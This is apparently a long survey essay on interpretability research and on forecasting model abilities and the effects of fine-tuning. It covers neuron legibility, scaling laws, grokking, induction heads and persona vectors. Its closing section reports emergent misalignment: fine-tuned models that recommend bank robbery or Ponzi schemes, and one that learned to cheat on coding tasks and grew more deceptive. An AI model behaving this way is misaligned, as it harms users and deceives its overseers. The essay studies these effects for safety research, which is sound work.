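Other work besides Goodfire's supports the case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) shows that single neurons in simple MLPs can specialise during training even though nothing in the design makes them do so.

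### What other researchers made of it

The essay drew both enthusiasm and irritation. One researcher at OpenAI called it an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes less favorable reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

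Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable estimates, because they measure different things. Someone could have a good one-line description of 90% of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a conversation. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He also works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or partnership with it, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make checks by outsiders more valuable, though they have no bearing on whether the results are right.

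Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a single neuron was usually not enough to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts.

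Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks both sides may be right about different parts of the network. She expects something like superposition in the running list of activations that each token carries through the layers, but not in the neurons. This is plausible because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, while the list through which they all communicate has only 5,120 numbers per token. If she is right, Cammarata's results for neurons don't show that researchers can read the list directly, and many safety tools work on the list.

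Combinations of neurons may matter too. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from groups of neurons that fire together, and these features steered three families of language model better than sparse autoencoders did. Related features shared some groups. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations were easier for people to interpret than the most important neurons and gave a more complete account of the network. AlexNet predates the design improvements that Cammarata credits with making networks legible, so this result may not apply to modern networks.

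The most direct challenge concerns size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the companion paper's test to 23 open models, with from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep per token so that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models, meaning those without experts, the necessary share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, from Google, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up:

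| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, a hundredfold increase in parameters brought a twentyfold increase in the neurons that matter for a single token. Even if each neuron were perfectly clear, the explanation would still grow with the model. For the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai found that the companion paper's rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes the expert that every token passes through.

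The same researchers suspect some of the clarity comes from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they sorted tokens into groups by an ordinary statistical method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. They have not yet tried this on the model Goodfire studied. They also measured how many neurons matter, not whether people can understand them, so their work does not test the 90% estimate.

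The case that networks divide into understandable parts is stronger than it was a year ago, at least for neurons when they fire strongly. But describing each part does not by itself explain what the parts do together, and the best evidence comes from models much smaller than frontier models.

### Whether the parts recur

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues, is still one of the most direct tests of whether a circuit found in one model exists in others. It follows several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens.

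One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found how GPT-2 Small does this, with attention heads, the units that move information between tokens:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this signal to turn attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies the name that remains, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.

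In the Pythia models, heads of these kinds appeared after similar amounts of training in models of all sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function later in training, but other heads took it over and the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used the same kinds of heads and much the same algorithm, although their circuits tended to contain more components. Biderman and colleagues summarise the study as finding consistent high-level mechanisms, with variation in the specific components.

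This is encouraging, but the models shared a design and training data, the tasks were simple, and the largest model was tiny by present standards. The Dallas circuit gives a little evidence from less similar models. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through the neurons of a model with public weights, and found small sets that map a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found the corresponding step in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different method. Two companies' models therefore appear to look up the state before they name the capital.

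Single neurons recur much less. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1–5% of the neurons had a counterpart in every copy that fired on the same text. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, so interpretable neurons may be more likely to recur. But if 90% of the neurons in a modern model are interpretable and only a few per cent recur, most of what a researcher learns about single neurons will not carry over to a model trained from a different seed. Repeating the comparison on modern models would help test this.

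Random seeds can change a model's behaviour as well as its components. Biderman and colleagues report that when chance decides which of several behaviours a model learns, each behaviour has its own internal mechanism. Slightly different training data can have a similar effect. Most research is on models trained mainly on English, and models trained in the same way learn some languages more easily than others.

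Changing a network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed this using small networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks place the numbers around a circle. Networks with ordinary attention mostly learned to turn by one number and then by the other, and read the answer from where they landed, while those with a simplified form of attention worked out the answer from the point halfway between the two numbers.

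The halfway method works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 5 have their midpoint in the direction of 4 o'clock, and so do 2 and 6, which also add up to 8. The numbers 9 and 11 add up to 20, which is 8 on the clock, and their midpoint is on the same line but in the opposite direction, towards 10 o'clock. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on all of these lines and so doesn't indicate the sum. The networks solved this by using several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

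Networks of both kinds can get every sum right, so testing only their answers would not tell them apart. Damaging one of the circles, or training the networks further on new sums, might make the two kinds fail on different pairs of numbers. An explanation of the first kind of network would be wrong for the second, even though the same ability recurs in both.

Cammarata's own results also show how much a network's legibility depends on its design. InceptionV1 became legible after changes that engineers made for other reasons, so later changes could make networks less legible again. He expects his approach to work for new designs because it has worked for old image networks, newer ones and transformers. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the work will transfer, perhaps until developers adopt networks that feed their output back into themselves more thoroughly.

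Parts probably recur most when a model is trained further, because it starts from its old weights. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models reuse the functions their neurons learned in the first large training run.

### Describing a circuit so that it can be found again

A forecaster can't use neuron numbers to find the same circuit in the next model, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer with *n* neurons has *n*! equivalent arrangements, and the random seed helps determine which one appears. In Llama, the neuron that adds "John" is number 2,760 of layer 28, but the neuron with that number in a sister model will almost certainly do something else.

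Descriptions of components' functions carry over better. "Some heads copy the name that occurs only once" was true of Pythia models of many sizes, even when the heads changed during training. A still more general description, such as "the model can work out who receives the drink", would stay true through almost any change, but a behavioural test could supply it without interpretability. A useful description has to be general enough to apply to the next model and specific enough to give a forecaster information that earlier models' test scores do not.

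How specific they need to be depends on the forecast. Knowing that smaller networks can add correctly on the clock may be enough to predict that a larger one will. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after damage or further training requires knowing whether it uses the turning method or the halfway method. As Biderman and colleagues point out, researchers who average over seeds have already decided that the differences between seeds are noise. That is sensible when forecasting a typical run but risky when forecasting a single expensive run, which has only one seed.

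It isn't always clear what would count as finding the same circuit again. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers the idea that circuits compete during training much as organisms do, and shows that the idea's predictions vary greatly with the definition of a circuit. Researchers will find the "same" circuit in every model if the definition is loose enough, but hardly ever if it requires matching components.

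Interventions can address this problem because they test a description against a result it predicts. A researcher who has traced how a small model names the capital of the state containing Dallas could predict, before examining a larger model, that it will also have a separate step for the state, and that replacing Texas with California in that step will change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the larger model gives some other answer, the description does not hold for that model. The method works only for abilities that the smaller model already has. When an ability first appears in the larger model, there is no earlier circuit to describe, and a forecaster would have to recognise the new mechanism while it was still forming.

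## Can new abilities be forecast during training?

Researchers trying to detect a new ability while it is still forming inside a network have to outperform forecasters who don't look inside, and those forecasters' methods improved in 2026.

### Forecasts that never look inside

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used formula in 2022, and according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) it is still the basis of scaling laws for pretraining:

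*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data. Developers find the five constants by fitting the formula to small training runs. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens give a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58, while 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens give about 1.94.

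The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 50 tokens long and the model must get every token right. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.90^50 of the time, or about 0.5%. At 95% per token it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. A developer who counted only fully correct answers would see almost nothing for most of the run and then a steep rise, although the model had been improving steadily.

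Test scores are much harder to forecast than loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls at first and then rises as models grow. The same paper reports that models with equal loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers usually change the data for the next model, which limits how useful this finding is for forecasting.

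### Whether the jumps are real

Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly in larger models or only seem to because of how tests are scored. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. A year later Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric can create this effect (*Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*). They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, confirmed two predictions about metrics in a survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and used similar choices of metric to make image networks appear to have emergent abilities too.

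If they are right, forecasters could easily handle cases like the 50-token example by tracking accuracy per token, extending that curve and calculating the rate of complete answers from it. This works for only some abilities. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can change smoothly, and still found abrupt improvement on two standard tests. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside networks.

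Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed a model of learning that accounts for both the smooth loss and the sudden abilities. A network learns many separate skills, each all at once, beginning with those it needs most often. Suppose that the *k*th skill matters in a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*², and that the network pays a fixed penalty wherever it lacks a skill it needs. After it has learned *n* skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

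1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + … ≈ 1/*n*

The avoidable loss is then 0.095 after 10 skills and 0.010 after 100, following a smooth curve like a scaling law. The 101st skill arrives as suddenly as the others but removes only about 1% of the remaining avoidable loss, too little to notice on a graph. Biderman and colleagues report that Kangaslahti and colleagues found breakthroughs of this kind in real training runs when they split the loss by type of example.

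### Lifting weak models off zero

Forecasters have no trend to extend when every existing model scores at the level of guessing. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning weak models on the task, which brought the ability out earlier. This is an emergence law, and it has two parts. One part describes how a model's score depends on its pretraining loss *L*:

score = *s* × max(*T* − *L*, 0) + *g*

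The score stays at the guessing level *g* until the loss falls below a threshold *T*, and then rises with slope *s*. The other part describes how the threshold depends on *n*, the number of examples used in fine-tuning:

*T*(*n*) = *k*(log *n*)^α + *C*

Fine-tuning on more examples moves the threshold towards weaker models. The researchers fitted both parts to fine-tuned models, then reduced *n* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

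Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the real one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it predicted the ability in models trained with 4.3 times as much compute. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figure was 3.9 times, but it was only 1.9 on a test of common sense and 2.3 on one of grammar. They compare this with GPT-4, for which OpenAI reported a 1,000-fold lead in compute on tasks where smaller models already had some success.

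Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed a difficult programming test, but the emergence law implied that a version with about 325 billion weights would begin to pass. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the weak models unchanged and make the test easier. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help *H*, and help can substitute for compute. In its simplest form the law is

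accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *C* is the logarithm of the training compute and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fitted version also allows for a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fit it to small models at every level of help and then set *H* to zero.

One forecast used hints from a stronger model to predict a model's GSM8K score from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It came within 3 percentage points of the real score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

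Any internal measurement now has to be judged against results like these. But a developer can use either method only for an ability that somebody has already thought of and written a test for. And the researchers tested both methods on existing models that they had set aside.

### Which passages a model will memorise

Forecasting memorisation is harder because it concerns individual passages, not an average score. A developer with private data in the training set wants to use a trial run that takes little compute to learn which passages the full model will repeat. A miss is much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a trial run, while a miss leads the developer to train a full model that leaks the passage. Barez and colleagues explain that the study which introduced the problem therefore prioritised recall, the share of memorised passages that the forecast catches. If the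 full model memorises 1,000 passages and the forecast flags 600 of them, recall is 60%, and 400 passages still leak.

Even half-trained checkpoints of the same model do not give good enough forecasts, perhaps partly because memorisation varies over the course of training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most readily 10–20% of the way through training, that they forget early passages unless they see them again, and that memorisation jumps at the very end, too late for a checkpoint from the middle of a run to show it.

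### Grokking: a method that forms out of sight

Developers can record some internal measurements, such as the size of the weights and of their updates, without understanding the model's mechanisms. In a controlled comparison, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) found that these measurements improved forecasts of a run's outcome over those using only loss and accuracy curves in every domain and task tested, though sometimes only slightly. Measuring a particular mechanism might give more warning, and grokking is the clearest example.

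Small networks sometimes answer all their training examples correctly early on, fail on new ones for thousands more steps, and then quite suddenly get those right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing. It added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, and it had trained on 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network uses the turning method, on several circles at once:

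1. It represents each input, *a* and *b*, by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa* or *wb*. Each circle has its own step size *w*.
2. It combines them by school trigonometry, for example cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), adds the results from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

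The cosine is 1 for the right answer on every circle. On a 12-hour clock, the right answer to 9 + 5 is 2. A circle where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees gives that answer a score of 1, but it also gives 0.87 to the neighbours, 1 and 3. On another circle, where each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from the two circles are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

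Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five circles. They then went back through the checkpoints, removed the circles from the output and measured the loss on the training examples. At first this made little difference, because the network was memorising. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the loss without the circles began to rise as the network came to depend on them. Performance on new examples improved sharply only after about 9,400 passes, when the network was getting rid of its memorised answers. The loss without the circles therefore began to rise about 8,000 passes before an ordinary test showed the sharp improvement.

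However, nobody could have used this measure as a warning, because the researchers had to examine the finished network to know which circles to remove. A network trained from another seed usually uses different circles.

Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why the network switches methods, and their explanation led to predictions. Training often includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Suppose memorising adds 1 unit of penalty per example and the general method has a fixed penalty of 3,000 units. With 1,000 examples, memorising has the smaller penalty, but with 5,000 the general method does, so training gradually shifts the network towards it.

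Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects, which experiments confirmed. A network that has already grokked should lose its ability to handle new examples if it trains further on a much smaller set. Near the break-even point, a network should end up only partly able to handle new examples. A curve fitted to earlier runs could hardly have predicted that further training would destroy an ability, so the first result is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can add to a forecast.

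The result is still far from letting researchers forecast a language model's abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can predict the delay in grokking from the task and the architecture. Grokking experiments also make many passes over a small dataset, often with strong weight decay. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numbers from these experiments apply to large-scale pretraining.

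### Induction heads and an altered architecture

Language models have their own well-documented example. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B again. A model can guess that C comes next even if it has never met the sequence before, using two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries the information that it followed B.
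2. When the model reaches the later B, an induction head looks for a token that followed B, finds C and raises its probability.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed this ability through training by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The difference measures how much a model gains from having more text to consult, and largely cancels out the model's general skill. If the loss is 2.9 on the 50th token and 2.5 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. In their models, the score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

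To test whether the link was causal, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that attention could use information about the previous token directly, without waiting for a previous-token head to form. Single-layer models, which normally never acquire the ability because the two heads have to work in sequence, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that lacking this part had prevented or delayed the ability, which researchers could not have established by disabling heads in a finished model.

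Other abilities follow a similar pattern. Barez and colleagues describe attention to grammatical structure that forms before a model improves on a grammar test, and circuits for recalling facts that form while scores on factual questions are still flat. Researchers delayed the grammar improvement by suppressing this attention. In some controlled experiments, many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was sudden, which gives some hope of forecasting such changes.

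### Measuring complexity without knowing the mechanism

All these measures depend on knowing what to look for. The local learning coefficient does not. Researchers take a network's current weights and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Let *V*(ε) be the volume that those settings occupy. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

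With one weight, *w*, the volume is a length. If the loss is *w*², it stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The *w*⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of values for *w* works almost equally well. The weight can therefore be specified less precisely, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

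Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of small transformers. It changed direction at points that matched known stages of development, including the formation of specialised attention heads. But the researchers matched the changes to the stages after training had finished, and according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. Developers also can't tell from a change in λ which ability will emerge.

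They judged more broadly in November 2026 that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective, which is a fair description of the cases above. Olsson's team, for example, already knew which ability had appeared. Varma's predictions are an exception, but they were about the effect of changing the data, not when an ability would appear.

### What chance decides

A developer usually trains one large model, so they need to know how well a forecast for a typical run applies to that particular run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, depending on the seed. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, all ten models learned it, but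 at different points in training. Larger models learned it sooner on average.

The researchers also took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the ability appeared and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it had mainly been missing those patterns.

Chance may even explain some of the jumps between model sizes. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* argues that training runs with different random seeds often split into groups that learn a task and groups that don't. If the probability of learning the task rose from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% across four model sizes, a developer who trained one model of each size would see only failures and successes, and could easily mistake the gradual change for a threshold.

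The broadest study of seeds, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), is more reassuring. It compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data. Runs of the same size went through similar phases at similar times and had similar average scores.

Their individual answers agreed much less. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

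κ = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *q* is the share expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If models choose among four equally likely answers, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two sister models agree on 62.5% of questions. A forecast of the average score could thus be right for every run, while a forecast of which questions the model would get right could be wrong for many of them.

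Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had sudden spikes in the loss and lower final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by simple statistics of its weights and sorted the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. The two faulty runs entered one state too early, long before their test scores fell, and never reached the next. But the researchers could not reliably predict final scores from the states until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete, by which point a developer would have saved little by stopping the run.

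Smaller findings suggest which details of training are stable across random seeds. Previous-token heads form at similar times in Pythia models with different seeds, but in different places in the network, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). Sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens are also consistent across five runs in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models did not. If that trend continues at greater sizes, chance may matter less for frontier models than these experiments imply, but the published comparisons cover only much smaller models.

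### Forecasts stated in advance

In a few studies from 2026, researchers fixed their rules before looking at the outcome. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) set a threshold of 89.5 for an internal signal in a model that was learning to answer questions in two steps. The signal reached 93.25 while the model was still getting only 2.5% of new questions right. This shows that an internal signal can appear before an ability does, but not how long the ability will take to follow.

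Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and predicted when an ability would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and they acquired the induction ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a previous-token head began to form before the ability appeared. Howe therefore predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after attention to the previous token in the first layer passed a fixed level. Howe recorded this rule in a public code repository before training the networks that would test it.

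| Networks tested | Rule | Abilities that arrived in the forecast window |
|---|---|---|
| Wider networks, with less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

An external rule based on the training loss ordered the original 30 runs as well as the internal alarm did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. But the loss rule gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, when the ability was already arriving, while the internal alarm gave 975. So the internal measurement added warning time in this experiment. It added less accuracy, because the runs were so similar that always guessing step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

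Howe also trained networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But when Howe designed a language in which a previous-token head is useful for reasons other than induction, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. The best forecasts in the study came from a rule that required both the internal alarm and the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour. This rule gave no false alarms in either kind of language, and it gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the new one.

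The fixed window of steps failed when Howe halved the learning rate, because the delay between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the ability, which led to the proportional rule in the last row of the table. That rule applies more widely but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the full range of arrival times in the original runs.

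Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tried a similar forecast on public language models. Dong used five Pythia models to estimate how long induction takes to appear after its previous-token head, then applied that estimate, unchanged, to six others. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error of 5%. The choice of head mattered, since the error was 42.5% with randomly chosen heads.

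This test was easier than it looks. The models had finished training long before, so their outcomes were already fixed, though not yet measured. Five of the six belonged to a version of the Pythia family trained on data without duplicates, and Howe found that the Pythia models acquire induction at almost the same point whatever their size. Predicting that the next model would behave like the last might have worked nearly as well. The public checkpoints are also sparse at that stage, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so Dong had to estimate the times in between.

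Dong suggests that the ability appears suddenly because the parts of a circuit may be of little use until all of them are in place, much as in the 50-token example. If each part contributed separately, disabling one should have left 50–83% of the ability, but in Pythia models it left a median of 17%. Such an explanation also suggests ways to intervene. Dong varied the share of repeated text in the training data of a model with 70 million weights. The ability did not appear in any of 12 runs with a share of 26% or less, but it appeared in four of five runs at 28%.

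Both studies conflict less than they may seem to with the claim by Baherwani and colleagues that the arrival of abilities is random. Someone who knows only the training recipe can't tell which seeds will acquire an ability early, but much of that uncertainty is gone once the previous-token head has started to form. The forecast therefore comes partway through the run, which leaves time to intervene but is too late to help a developer decide whether to start.

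So far these forecasts cover one simple ability in small models, and researchers had known its precursor since 2022. Nobody knows of an equivalent precursor for most of the abilities that worry developers. Howe notes that finding one is a task for mechanistic interpretability, and that a lab that trains only one frontier model has no similar training runs to calibrate the alarm with.

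## Can the effects of further training be forecast?

Forecasting the effects of further training is the most direct test of whether examining a model's internals helps predict how it will change, because the model and usually the new data already exist. Fine-tuning a mid-sized model often takes hours, so researchers can check a forecast the same day. If internal measurements don't improve forecasts here, they are unlikely to do so for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

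### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. A researcher needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words:

1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and the other forbidding it, and writes questions that give the trait a chance to show.
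2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researcher averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other, which gives the persona vector *v*.

This method is much like the one used to make the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5, except that it uses many answers instead of a single pair of prompts.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, the researcher runs its answers through the unchanged model and measures how far the activations lie along *v*, using the projection *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖. The model's own answers to the same questions provide the baseline, because training on text the model would have written anyway should change little. If the dataset's answers have an average projection of 3.5 on the flattery vector and the model's own answers average 2.0, the gap of 1.5 suggests that training will make the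 model more flattering. According to Barez and colleagues, projections can flag both whole datasets and single examples that would induce a trait.

After training, a developer can check how far the model has moved along the vector. Barez and colleagues report that this movement correlates strongly with both intended and unintended changes in the model's personality, which is good evidence that the vector tracks the trait. But the movement can be measured only after training, so the correlation does not show how accurate the forecast from the data was.

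Researchers can also use persona vectors to limit the change. During fine-tuning, they add *v* to the activations, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. The added vector already supplies what the model would otherwise learn from the data, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change. When the researchers remove the vector after training, the model shows less of the trait than if it had been trained without the vector.

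The method is useful only if the directions largely survive further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and found that even vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished assistant. Further training seemed to leave each direction in place but change how strongly the trait showed, mostly by suppressing it during preference tuning. However, extraction can fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the standard recipe found no usable direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked. A developer who finds no vector for a trait therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the trait.

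### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Persona vectors can be used to predict changes only in traits that somebody has thought to describe, and fine-tuning can change a model in ways that nobody expected. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment.

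In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward gives the model far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

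To find out what that was, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models to see whether that cured it.
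3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the passages that activated them.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. This suggests that the damage spreads because a model can lower its loss on bad car advice by acting more like a character who gives bad advice, and such characters also behave badly in other ways. Among the models the team examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

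The most important result for forecasting was that it took less bad training data to make the toxic persona feature more active than to raise scores on the misalignment test. When models were trained on a mix of good and bad answers, they scored above 0% on the test only if at least 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature was already much more active when 5% was bad. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

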